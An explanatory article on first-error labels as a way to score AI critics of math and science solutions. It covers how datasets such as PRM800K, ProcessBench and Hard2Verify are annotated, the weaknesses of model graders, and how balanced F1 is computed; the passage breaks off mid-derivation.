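# First-error labels: scoring AI critics by whether they find the first wrong step

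## What is a first-error label, and why score a critic by it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually answer a hard mathematics or physics question by writing out their working before giving a result. A *solution* is this worked answer, divided into numbered steps. Solutions contain mistakes, and anyone who relies on them or trains another model on them wants to know where the mistakes are. People cannot read them all, and many could not judge those for the hardest problems, so researchers increasingly use a second model to check the solutions.

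A *critic* is a language model that receives a problem and another model's solution and writes a *critique*, which comments on the steps, gives a verdict and explains what is wrong. A *process reward model* gives each step a score, usually without an explanation. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. It was better at picking correct solutions out of a large pool than an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether whole solutions came out right.

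A *first-error label* is an answer key for both kinds of checker. It is a number giving the position of the earliest step that human experts judged wrong, or a marker such as -1 if they found every step sound. A critic that gives the same position has *localized* the error. This is harder than *detection*, which only requires saying that the solution has an error somewhere.

### The trouble with grading critiques

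A critique is free text, so someone has to judge how good it is. It can be hard to say whether a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim is better than one that makes two minor complaints and gets nothing wrong. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) faced this problem at OpenAI when they trained CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, as they describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They split the question up by asking paid programmers to rate each critique on several seven-point scales, including whether it missed severe problems, whether it invented any, and how good it was overall.

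Two raters who compared the same pair of critiques on overall quality often disagreed. They agreed much more on whether a critique caught a specific bug that had been described to them in writing. Judging critiques was also slow. Programmers from the same pool took a median of about fifty minutes per example to write their own critiques, and judging someone else's critique of unfamiliar code requires much of the same reading.

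The cheap alternative is a *model grader*, a language model that scores the critiques. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) lists biases in such graders related to a text's length and position, as well as models' preference for their own output. In *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a benchmark for critics that handle images as well as text, GPT-4.1 tended to give higher scores to longer and more elaborate critiques.

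Better prompts might fix a grader's bias toward long critiques, but *circularity* is harder to fix. To grade a critique, the grader has to determine whether the step the critique flags is really wrong, which is the same ability being tested in the critic. If the grader and critic both miss the same kind of error, the grader will pass a critique that overlooks it and may mark down one that finds it.

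*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers as the answer key for multiple-choice questions to show how a model judge misgrades other models. The judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated weaker models. It also underrated stronger ones, because it gave no credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong. Underrating seems the worse problem for critics, since the ones most worth measuring are those that find errors the available graders miss. Shared mistakes were common. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance.

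Using a grader from another company helps less than one might hope, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested nine judges and found that each gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which of two responses was better. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The team estimated that the three votes carried about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

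None of these three studies had models grade critiques of worked solutions, so their figures do not carry over directly, though the mechanism should. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, comes closer. A model judge flagged 15 steps in answers that had reached the right result, and a human expert confirmed 7 of them as errors. The sample is tiny, but a judge whose flags are wrong about half the time is a poor standard for scoring critics.

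### Reducing a critique to one number

McAleese and colleagues had already found half of the remedy by identifying the error beforehand and asking only whether the critic found it. Someone still had to read the critique to answer that question, and first-error scoring removes the need to do so.

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a critique as a comment on each step, a conclusion, and a corrected solution. The conclusion contains a verdict of right or wrong and the index of the first wrong step. First-error scoring uses only the index.

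*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of the task and contains 3,400 labelled solutions to mathematics problems. Given a problem *P* and a solution with steps *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁, the critic must return one index *i* from {-1, 0, 1, …, *n* - 1}. An index of 0 or more identifies the step with the earliest error, and -1 means that every step is correct. The label has the same form, and a program checks whether the two numbers are equal. The prompt, which EvalScope's *ProcessBench* documentation reproduces, is an instruction to critique the solution paragraph by paragraph and put the index in a box at the end, where the program can find it. The program can also score a process reward model, using as its answer the first step that the model marks as wrong or scores below a set threshold.

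The label marks only the first error because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, it becomes unclear what counts as correct after a mistake. If one step finds *x* = 2 where *x* should be 3, the next may apply flawless algebra to the wrong number, and reasonable people will disagree about whether that next step is an error. The first mistake avoids this problem because every step before it is sound. Lightman and colleagues add a practical reason. When a solution has no easily checked final answer, judging it correct or incorrect is equivalent to looking for its first mistake, so labeling that mistake takes an expert little more work than giving the verdict alone.

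### A worked example

One ProcessBench problem asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered in five steps, numbered from 0:

- Step 0: cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° - 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: cos θ = cos(180° - θ), so cos 208° = cos(-28°).
- Step 3: cos(-θ) = cos θ, so cos(-28°) = cos 28°.
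- Step 4: therefore *n* = 28.

Steps 0 and 1 are correct. The first error is in step 2, so the label is 2. The identity in that step has the wrong sign, because cos(180° - θ) equals -cos θ. The cosine of 208° is about -0.88 and that of 28° is about +0.88, so the two angles are not interchangeable. The solution needed the identity cos θ = cos(360° - θ), which turns 208° into 152°, the right answer. Step 3 uses a true fact about cosine, and step 4 reads off the result.

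An earlier version of *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a critique of this solution written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model trained to reason at length. The critique accepts steps 0 and 1, questions the identity in step 2, and tests it at 30°. The cosine of 150° is -√3/2 and the cosine of 30° is √3/2, so the identity fails, and the critique ends with a boxed 2. It also states that cos(180° + θ) = -cos θ, but dismisses this formula as not directly applicable. The formula does apply, because 208° is 180° + 28°, and it shows the error directly by giving cos 208° = -cos 28°.

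The scorer compares the boxed 2 with the label and records a hit, without taking into account the good test or the missed shortcut. It would record the same hit for a critique that consisted of the boxed 2 alone, or one that blamed step 2 for an absurd reason. A critic would get no credit if it correctly argued that 28 must be wrong because cosine is negative at 208° and positive at 28°, but then boxed 4, the step that announces the answer.

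The label is also coarse, because it marks a whole paragraph even when only part of it is wrong. In a grade-school problem that EvalScope prints, neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on a lawn, take back a third of them, paint those six white and return them. Step 1 of the solution correctly works out that 12 pink flamingos remain, but then adds the six repainted ones to the pink total while also counting them as white. The label is 1, which covers both the correct subtraction and the error.

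### Why the final answer will not do

All of this takes expert labour, and there is a much cheaper check. Many problems come with a *reference answer*, the known final result, and a program can compare a solution's answer with it. But bad reasoning can arrive at a good answer. Lightman and colleagues noted that automatic grading by final answer misgrades such solutions. Zheng and colleagues counted them:

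| Source of problems | Solutions with a correct final answer | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad) | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

On the hardest set, a correct answer was almost no evidence that the working was sound. These solutions came from twelve open Qwen and Llama models from 2024, all far weaker than today's best, so the table doesn't describe current systems.

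There is less evidence on newer models, and it suggests a less severe problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. The subject and the rules for what counts as an error both differ from ProcessBench, so the drop from 52% to 16% does not establish a trend.

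Yeadon and colleagues also examined how each false step affected the argument. Eight were in an exploratory branch or were repaired later in the solution, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that did not affect the requested result. Only two invalidated the argument for the answer. In one, the question was whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly said that it goes down, but its reason was that the *amplitude* falls, which does not show that the frequency does.

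Two in 154 is a small share, which weakens the more alarming reading of the ProcessBench table. Zheng and colleagues did not sort the wrong steps by consequence, so we can't tell from the published counts how many of the 259 in the bottom row mattered.

Lucky solutions are only part of the case against final answers. Yeadon and colleagues calculated how well a checker would do if it ignored the reasoning and flagged every solution whose answer differed from the reference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of erroneous solutions it flags and the share of clean ones it passes, is 0.888. The best of the eight models they tested as critics, working without the reference answer, reached 0.844. So a checker that reads no reasoning can beat a frontier model at detecting erroneous solutions, but it cannot identify the wrong step, as a test of localization would show.

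Other problems have no short answer to compare. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from recent mathematics competitions, and 78.5% of its solutions respond to open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof. The only way to grade a proof is to go through its steps. The benchmark includes the same task as ProcessBench, which is to find the first wrong step or answer -1 if there is none.

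### Two senses of "objective"

At least the comparison behind this kind of score is objective. A program checks whether two numbers match, so anyone who reruns it on the same outputs gets the same result.

The label records what some experts judged under some definition of an error, and the definitions differ. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if the solution needs it. Pandit and colleagues are stricter and give no credit to a step that relies on a result the solution has not properly supported. Yeadon and colleagues do not call a plausible claim false merely because its proof is missing. If a solution skips a necessary proof in step 3 and miscalculates in step 6, the first two teams could well label it 3 and the third 6, each correctly by its own definition. Experts using the same definition also disagree. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions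 because the experts did not agree, and they acknowledge that some of the labels they kept may be inaccurate, especially on Olympiad-level problems.

First-error labels still depend on human judgement, but the experts judge the solution once, before any critic has commented on it, so a critique's length or fluency, or the critic's maker, cannot sway them. The same labels can then be used to score every later critic. They also avoid a model grader's blind spots, provided that people made them without relying on models. Yeadon and colleagues did rely partly on models. They combined physicists' annotations with the outcome of a debate between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and therefore did not test either model as a critic.

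## How do experts make the labels?

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind set a pattern that later teams have varied in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They showed annotators a grade-school problem from GSM8K, a reference solution (a full worked answer known to be correct) and a model's solution, and asked them to identify the first step that contained a "major mistake", if there was one. A step qualified if it stated something incorrect, or if the solution could no longer reach the right result without undoing it, even if the step contained nothing false.

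In one example, a leaking boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet it travels. The model divided 2 by 10 and wrote that the boat took in 0.2 litres for every ten feet. The division is right, but 0.2 litres is the amount per foot. The annotator marked that step as wrong, even though the solution reached the correct answer of 16 litres.

Annotators marked each solution with the number of its first wrong step. The team counted every step before that one as correct, and that step and everything after it as incorrect, so 1,560 solutions yielded 9,856 step labels. At first, the team also asked annotators to write a corrected version of the mistaken step, but struggled to explain precisely what they wanted. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution when the model had been following a different, valid route. The team also had no easy way to measure whether two annotators'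 corrections agreed, whereas they could easily compare step numbers.

Most applicants could not reliably find the first major mistake, even in solutions to grade-school problems. They were tested on solutions where three researchers had all agreed on that mistake, and they had to mark at least three out of four correctly. Of 91 candidates, 21 joined the pool. The team later removed 4 who agreed too rarely with the other labelers, which reduced the training data by about a fifth.

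### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues applied the method on a far larger scale, to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Labelers for their dataset, PRM800K, marked a step *positive* if it was correct and moved the solution forward, *neutral* if it was acceptable but made no progress, and *negative* otherwise. They also used *neutral* for doubtful cases, such as a subtly misleading step, so that the team could decide later how to treat them.

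In PRM800K, a step was acceptable only if all its computations were easy to verify. A labeler who followed this rule strictly would mark a correct step negative if it skipped a long calculation, so the first negative step is not always an error.

The team collected the labels in two phases. In the first, labelers built each solution one step at a time. The model generated several candidates for the next step, the labeler marked each one, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate. If every candidate was negative, labelers could write a step themselves. This was slow because many candidates repeated each other, and solutions could include long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. The first phase produced only about 5% of the labels.

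For the second phase, the team generated whole solutions in advance, and labelers read each one only as far as its first negative step. A process reward model learns little from obvious mistakes, so the team looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which ended in a wrong final answer but got a high score from their best reward model so far. That model must have misjudged at least one step in each of them. The team worked in ten rounds and retrained the model between rounds. Only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions reach the correct answer, although 74.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

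Lightman and colleagues showed labelers the final answer to each problem but no reference solution, because they did not want to bias them towards one route. They thought the answer would help labelers notice their own misunderstandings. Before the second phase, every labeler took a screening test of 30 questions for which researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably be called wrong. Only labelers who agreed with these labels at least 75% of the time continued to the second phase. The team mixed more test questions into each round and removed labelers whose work got worse.

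In total they collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. For training they discarded the quality-control labels and any from tasks that a labeler couldn't complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Dropping the unfinished tasks probably removed some of the hardest solutions.

### Test sets drawn from PRM800K

PRM800K works well for training, but its design makes it awkward for testing critics. If a recorded solution stops at its first error, a critic can always find the error by naming the last step. The missing final answer also shows that the solution contains an error. Zheng and colleagues report that all the second-phase test solutions stop this way, and they count only 90 complete solutions, all from the first phase, as usable test cases.

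Those 90 first-phase solutions continue only from steps that a labeler accepted or wrote, so they are not quite what a model would produce unaided. They also probably contain few errors, since 85.1% of first-phase solutions end correctly.

In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore tested error-finding on new solutions. They recruited undergraduates with a solid mathematical background to label 159 of these solutions, and the students marked a first error in 83. All 159 reach the correct final answer, so a critic cannot use a wrong answer as a clue.

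The same team did use 300 solutions from PRM800K's test set, but to test whether a checker could spot redundant steps. Half of the solutions contain such steps. Early stopping does less harm here because the neutral labels the team relied on come before the point where a solution breaks off.

Xia and colleagues read a neutral label as "valid but redundant". When Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, they counted positive and neutral steps as correct and only negative steps as wrong. Lightman and colleagues had also got their best results by treating neutral steps as positive. This is sensible for most neutral steps, but it also counts subtly misleading ones as correct, so first-error labels derived this way will sometimes fall later in a solution than a stricter annotator would have put them.

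PRM800K also complicates other test sets that use MATH problems. MATH's training set was too small for Lightman and colleagues, so they moved 4,500 problems from its test set into their training data and kept only 500 for testing. ProcessBench takes problems from the same test set, so a reward model trained on PRM800K may have learned from human labels on other solutions to problems in ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues removed the overlapping problems before training their own model, and anyone else who trains on PRM800K would have to do the same for a fair ProcessBench score.

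### Five later datasets

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) went beyond mathematics with the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset. Google's PaLM 2 model worked through five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic and matching brackets. The team picked tasks that PaLM 2 did badly, where mistakes would be unambiguous and annotators would need no special knowledge. In one solution, PaLM 2 omits "hypochlorite" at the fourth step while sorting four words, so that step gets the label.

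*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,999 solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Nearly half are for ordinary GSM8K problems. Most of the others are for reversed versions, which give the answer and hide one of the inputs, and 222 are short programs. Annotators recorded the position of the first error and wrote the reason for it.

ProcessBench and Hard2Verify came next. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then applied ProcessBench's procedure to four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning.

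| Dataset | Solutions | Models that wrote them | Annotators | How disputes end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 1,560 | 1 | 21 who passed a test | Team drops unreliable annotators |
| PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues | about 75,000 | 1 | Labelers who passed a test | Team drops unreliable labelers |
| BIG-Bench Mistake, Tyen and colleagues | 2,186 | 1 | At least 3 non-experts per solution; mostly a program for the bracket task | Majority label |
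| MR-GSM8K, Zeng and colleagues | 2,999 | 1 | 2 trained annotators per solution | A supervisor decides |
| ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues | 3,400 | 12 | 3 to 5 per solution, with doctoral-level mathematics | Three must agree, or the team discards the solution |
| Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues | 200 | 3 | 52 in all, 35 with a graduate degree | Three rounds of review |
| LSR-Ben, Sun and colleagues | 3,595 | 15 | 3 per solution, with bachelor's degrees | Majority after two rounds of rebuttal, or discard |

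### Which solutions to label

Experts who check a correct solution find no error to label, so most teams make sure their samples include many flawed solutions. For each of the four tasks that people labelled, Tyen and colleagues took 255 solutions with a wrong final answer and 45 with a right one. Zeng and colleagues set their model's sampling so that about half its answers would be wrong. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues took equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, but many of those with right answers contained a wrong step, so the final set had 2,221 solutions with errors and 1,179 without.

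These proportions reflect the teams' choices, not how often models make mistakes. Which solutions are included also depends largely on their final answers, and a sample made up mostly of wrong answers favours errors that change the result over flaws that don't.

To build Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues gave 80 Olympiad problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, took one solution per problem from each, and filtered the results down to 200. They did not balance correct and flawed solutions, so the mix is closer to what a critic would be given if people used it on such problems. But fully correct solutions are scarce. Only 4 of the 72 Claude Sonnet 4 solutions left after filtering had no errors.

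It also matters which models wrote the solutions. Zeng and colleagues took every solution from MetaMath-7B, a small model tuned for mathematics, and they acknowledge that other models, and people, may make different kinds of mistakes. A critic could therefore do well on their set just by catching the mistakes typical of that model. ProcessBench reduces this risk by using twelve models, though all are from the Qwen and Llama families. For the two Olympiad-level sources, the team also left out models that solved too few problems. Sun and colleagues used eleven open models and four closed ones.

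Drawing solutions from more models does not keep a dataset current. The solutions in Hard2Verify came from frontier models, but those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may make different kinds of mistakes.

Almost all the problems are public, so a critic may have seen a problem and its answer in training, which is known as *contamination*. Lightman and colleagues saw no clear signs that their models had memorized MATH problems but could not rule it out. Zeng and colleagues argue that asking models to mark solutions makes a test robust against contamination. They point out that models with similar scores on GSM8K differed widely in how well they marked solutions to its problems.

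That result shows that memorizing answers is not enough, but it can still help. A critic that has memorized the final answer can immediately detect that a solution with a different answer contains an error, though not where the error is. Memorizing the published solution gives a much larger advantage, because the critic can compare it step by step with the solution being checked.

Pandit and colleagues tried to keep models from relying on memorised answers by using competitions from 2024 and 2025 and by favouring open-ended questions, which have no short answer to remember. Recent problems offer this protection only temporarily. The latest ones in the set became public in July 2025, and models trained since then may well have seen them and the official solutions.

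### Where one step ends

The simplest way to divide a solution into steps is to cut it at line breaks. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line. Tyen and colleagues had PaLM 2 generate one line at a time. Both methods keep the model's own wording, but they give tidy steps only because each team controlled how its model wrote.

Splitting solutions into steps at line breaks can also go wrong. In one of Uesato and colleagues' solutions, a blank line before the final answer counted as a step. An annotator marked it as the first error, although the researchers considered the solution correct. In MR-GSM8K, the splitting failed on ten problems, so the annotators divided those solutions by hand.

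Dividing solutions into steps is harder when they come from many models, because each model formats its work differently. Zheng and colleagues found that some models used so many line breaks that they produced fragments with no complete thought, while others put several arguments in one paragraph. Annotators cannot apply one standard to both. The team therefore removed all the line breaks and asked another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert new ones without altering the text. It changed the wording in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team discarded any solution whose final answer had changed.

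Sun and colleagues did the same with a newer Qwen model, then checked 360 solutions by hand. They concluded that the steps had become more even and that fewer were logically incomplete.

A drawback of re-splitting is that the model's step boundaries limit which steps annotators can choose. If the model cuts one faulty argument in two, annotators may disagree about which half to mark as the first error even though they agree about what went wrong.

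Pandit and colleagues prompted the models that wrote the proofs to divide them into steps, each between a pair of tags. They then filtered out solutions that consisted of a few long, dense steps. The remaining 200 solutions have 1,860 steps, a little over nine each on average. The filter made annotation easier, but it also removed dense proofs from the benchmark, so critics are not tested on them.

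### What counts as wrong

Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators four kinds of error to look for:

- mathematical errors, such as a miscalculation or a misapplied formula;
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption;
- conceptual errors, where the solution misunderstands an idea or the problem;
- completeness errors, where it omits a condition or justification that it needs.

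The list was a guide, and annotators could use their own expertise to mark other errors. They did not have to record the kind of error, because the team thought sorting errors into categories was impractical. Sun and colleagues did ask for a category and a cause. One of their categories is for steps that contradict the problem, for example if John is in New York in the problem but lives in London in the solution. Recording these details takes more work, but it lets researchers see which kinds of error a critic tends to miss.

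Under MR-GSM8K's annotation manual, annotators do not count a redundant or repetitive step as an error as long as it does not prevent the solution from reaching the right result. Lightman and colleagues' three labels separate such steps from useful ones, but a dataset with a single number per solution cannot record that distinction.

Omissions are harder to label because the missing material has no step to mark. If a proof about all real numbers omits zero, an annotator could mark either the step that divides the numbers into positive and negative or the step that declares the theorem proved. Under the convention Pandit and colleagues chose, annotators mark the last step if the whole proof misses a case. If the gap is in an intermediate result, they mark the step that states that result. In their example, a proof divides the real numbers into positives and negatives but treats only the positive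 integers in its first case, so annotators mark the step that concludes that case.

Such a rule keeps annotators consistent, but a critic would have to guess it. The prompt that Pandit and colleagues gave to critics describes a wrong step as one that contains a mathematical error or a logical inconsistency, or that builds on an earlier error. It does not specify which step to mark when a case is missing. A critic that noticed the forgotten zero and blamed the step that made the division would not match the label, even though it had correctly identified the problem.

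When a model wrote something like "the second case is similar", the same annotators had to check that the earlier argument carried over and that its assumptions still held, rather than automatically mark the step wrong. This often means working out the case that the model skipped.

### When to stop

Tyen and colleagues' annotators stopped at the first wrong step, as Lightman and colleagues' labelers had done in their second phase. Annotators who stop there don't have to decide how to judge a valid deduction from a false result. Stopping also saves time, especially when the error comes near the beginning. Many errors in ProcessBench come early, often within the first four steps on the easier problems.

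Hard2Verify's annotators judged every step. They could do so consistently because, under the guidelines, any step that depends on an earlier error counts as wrong. For example, if step 1 says that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 correctly adds 5 to get 8, both steps are wrong. Annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong under this rule.

Uesato and colleagues' data also have a label on every step, but people judged the steps only up to the first mistake, and the team filled in the rest. In Hard2Verify, a later step that does not depend on the error can still count as correct. A full set of labels also provides the first-error label, which is the earliest step marked wrong, but full labelling takes considerable time. For Hard2Verify, grading took an average of 90 minutes per solution and reviewing took 63, the longest solution took up to four hours, and the whole project used more than 500 hours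 of labour.

### What help annotators get

Zheng and colleagues found that even mathematicians with doctoral-level training struggled to check a model's solutions to Olympiad problems. When they were not sure how a correct solution would go, they hesitated, worked more slowly and produced worse labels. The team then gave them the reference solutions and told them to keep checking the model's work step by step.

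Zheng and colleagues gave annotators reference solutions, which Lightman and colleagues had withheld for fear of bias. The failed corrections that Uesato and colleagues collected give some support to that fear, because annotators drifted back to the reference solution's approach. An annotator who knows one approach may mistake an unfamiliar but valid step for an error. Pandit and colleagues also supplied official solutions, and their guidelines warn that each is only one of several valid approaches. Zheng and colleagues cite annotators' feedback as the reason for their change, not a comparison of labels made with and without the solutions, so it is hard to say how much bias remains. On problems this hard, bias is probably the smaller danger, since an annotator who cannot follow the mathematics cannot give a useful label.

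Zeng and colleagues warned their annotators that some of GSM8K's published reference solutions reach the right final answer through faulty working.

The label records the first error that experts could find with a correct solution beside them, but a critic normally has to find that error from the problem alone. A memorized solution is therefore more of a concern, because it gives the critic the same aid the annotators had.

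Hard2Verify's annotators could also use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models, though the language models were allowed "strictly as assistive aids". Using them is understandable when a proof takes an hour and a half to grade. But an annotator who relies on a model to check a lemma may mislabel the proof by missing the kinds of error that the model misses.

### How disputes end

Capable annotators sometimes disagree about which step is the first wrong one, and teams settle this by a vote, a supervisor's decision or a discussion. Tyen and colleagues took the majority label from at least three people. ProcessBench has a stricter rule, in which three experts label each solution independently and, if they disagree, the team adds a fourth and then a fifth until three have given the same label. If the five split two, two and one, the team discards the solution.

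Because the experts work separately, three matching answers are evidence that the error is where they say it is. But the discarded solutions are not a random sample. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these may include especially hard problems. Solutions whose first error is debatable will also tend to be discarded, so the benchmark is probably more clear-cut than the work a critic would face in practice.

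In MR-GSM8K, two people label each solution, and a supervisor decides if they disagree about whether it is correct or which step is the first wrong one. Half of the solutions then get a second check, and the researchers inspect about a tenth themselves. Solutions don't have to be discarded when annotators disagree, but a disputed label may rest on one person's opinion. Hard2Verify uses one round of annotation followed by three rounds of review. Reviewing an existing label is quicker than labeling from scratch, but it makes it easier to repeat a mistake.

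When three annotators disagree about a solution, Sun and colleagues show each one the others' labels and reasons, and each can accept them or write a rebuttal. In a second round, the annotators read the rebuttals and decide whether to change their labels. The team keeps the solution if at least two then agree. It discarded only about 15% of solutions, half the share that ProcessBench discarded. Discussion can help when one annotator saw an error that the other two missed. It can also lead someone to give way to a confident colleague, so agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than agreement between people who never saw each other's answers.

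The final answer provides one last check on the labels. If the answer is wrong, the solution should contain an error, so a label of "no error" suggests that the annotators or the answer key are wrong. Zheng and colleagues discarded such cases, as did Sun and colleagues. Tyen and colleagues seem to have kept some. Their arithmetic task has 255 solutions with wrong answers but only 238 with a labelled mistake, so at least 17 have a wrong answer and no error marked. Their program compared answers by exact match, so some of these may be right answers in an unexpected format. This check is not available for the open-ended problems that make up most of Hard2Verify.

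## How does a located step become a score?

A critic's answer on each solution either matches the label or doesn't, and a benchmark has to combine hundreds or thousands of these results into one score for comparing critics. The share of correct answers is a poor choice because it depends on how many of the benchmark's solutions have no errors. A critic that always returned -1 (no error) would be right on 35% of ProcessBench but only about 21% of Hard2Verify.

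### Two accuracies and their mean

Zheng and colleagues therefore calculate two accuracies for each critic:

- *a*, the accuracy on erroneous solutions, is the share of them for which the critic returns exactly the labelled step. Returning -1 and blaming the wrong step both count as failures.
- *b*, the accuracy on clean solutions, is the share of them for which the critic returns -1.

*Balanced F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

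balanced F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

*Balanced accuracy* is the ordinary average of *a* and *b*, (*a* + *b*)/2. The name "balanced F1" comes from Pandit and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues call balanced F1 the F1 score, and some recent papers still do, including *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026).

The shorter name, F1, is confusing because it normally means the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the share of erroneous solutions that a critic flags. Precision is the share of flagged solutions that are erroneous, so it rises when a larger share of the benchmark's solutions are erroneous, even if the critic's behavior doesn't change. Balanced F1 replaces precision with accuracy on clean solutions, so it doesn't depend on the proportion of erroneous solutions.

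Suppose three critics check 80 erroneous solutions and 20 clean ones. The counts are invented. The last column gives ordinary F1 for detection alone.

| Critic | Erroneous, right step | Erroneous, flagged at any step | Clean, passed | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 | Ordinary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 16 of 80 | 24 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 57.5% | 33.0% | 45.7% |
| Trigger-happy | 40 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 30.0% | 16.7% | 89.9% |
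| Even-handed | 40 of 80 | 60 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 55.0% | 54.5% | 81.1% |

Ordinary F1 ranks the trigger-happy critic first, even though it raises a false alarm on 18 of the 20 clean solutions. The sample has so few clean solutions that these alarms barely reduce the critic's precision. Balanced accuracy ranks the cautious critic first, despite it finding only a fifth of the errors. Balanced F1 ranks the even-handed critic first by a wide margin, because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs and can never exceed twice that value.

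Real critics show both kinds of imbalance. On ProcessBench's grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed every clean solution but located only 15.5% of the errors, so its balanced F1 was 26.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 44.4% of the errors but passed only 6.2% of the clean solutions, so its balanced F1 was 10.9.

A critic that approves everything has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so its balanced accuracy is 50% and its balanced F1 is 0%. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct nearly did this on Hard2Verify. Its published percentages correspond to approving 41 of 42 clean solutions and locating the error in 2 of 158 erroneous ones. Its balanced accuracy of 49.44% was higher than that of several critics that found far more errors, but its balanced F1 was 2.50%.

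Balanced F1 does not show which of a critic's two accuracies is higher. A critic with *a* = 30% and *b* = 90% scores 45%, as does one with the figures reversed. Someone screening thousands of mostly sound solutions would much prefer the first, while someone checking a single important proof might prefer the second. The two accuracies are more informative than their mean, and Zheng and colleagues and Pandit and colleagues both publish them.

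The name "balanced accuracy" also covers two different quantities. Yeadon and colleagues use it for detection, so a critic gets credit for flagging an erroneous solution even if it identifies the wrong step. Pandit and colleagues calculate it both for detection and for locating the first wrong step, and the two scores can differ widely. When GPT-5 gave a verdict on every step, its balanced accuracy was 89.69 for detection and 76.72 for locating the first wrong step.

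Because *b* counts as much as *a*, a benchmark with few clean solutions gives noisy scores. GPT-5 accepted 33 of Hard2Verify's 42 clean solutions, or 78.57%. The usual approximation gives that figure a 95% margin of error of about ±12 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two critics may be due to chance.

Several solutions to the same problem add to the uncertainty because they are not independent tests. To account for this, Yeadon and colleagues resampled the questions with replacement 2,000 times, keeping each question's three solutions together, and recalculated the results each time. On average, their eight critics located 26.1% of the errors exactly, with an interval from 21.2% to 31.2%.

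### What a guesser would score

Whether a balanced F1 of 30 is poor depends on what a critic could score without reading the solutions. Pandit and colleagues put random guessing at 50, assuming that a guesser is right on half of the erroneous solutions and half of the clean ones. That is true of a coin toss between "has an error" and "has no error", but a guesser who must also name the exact step will do much worse.

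None of these papers gives a guessing score for balanced F1 on the exact-step task, but it follows from the definitions. Suppose a guesser flags each solution with probability *p* and, when it flags one, picks one of the *n* steps at random. It passes a clean solution with probability 1 - *p*, and it names the right step in an erroneous one with probability *p*/*n*. Therefore

*a* = *p*/*n*,  *b* = 1 - *p*,  balanced F1 = 2*p*(1 - *p*) / (*p* + *n*(1 - *p*))

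The guesser can choose *p* to make this as large as possible. Two divided by balanced F1 equals *n*/*p* + 1/(1 - *p*), so the best *p* is the one that makes this sum smallest. Setting its derivative to zero gives *p*/(1 - *p*) = √*n*, and the best score is

2 / (1 + √*n*)²

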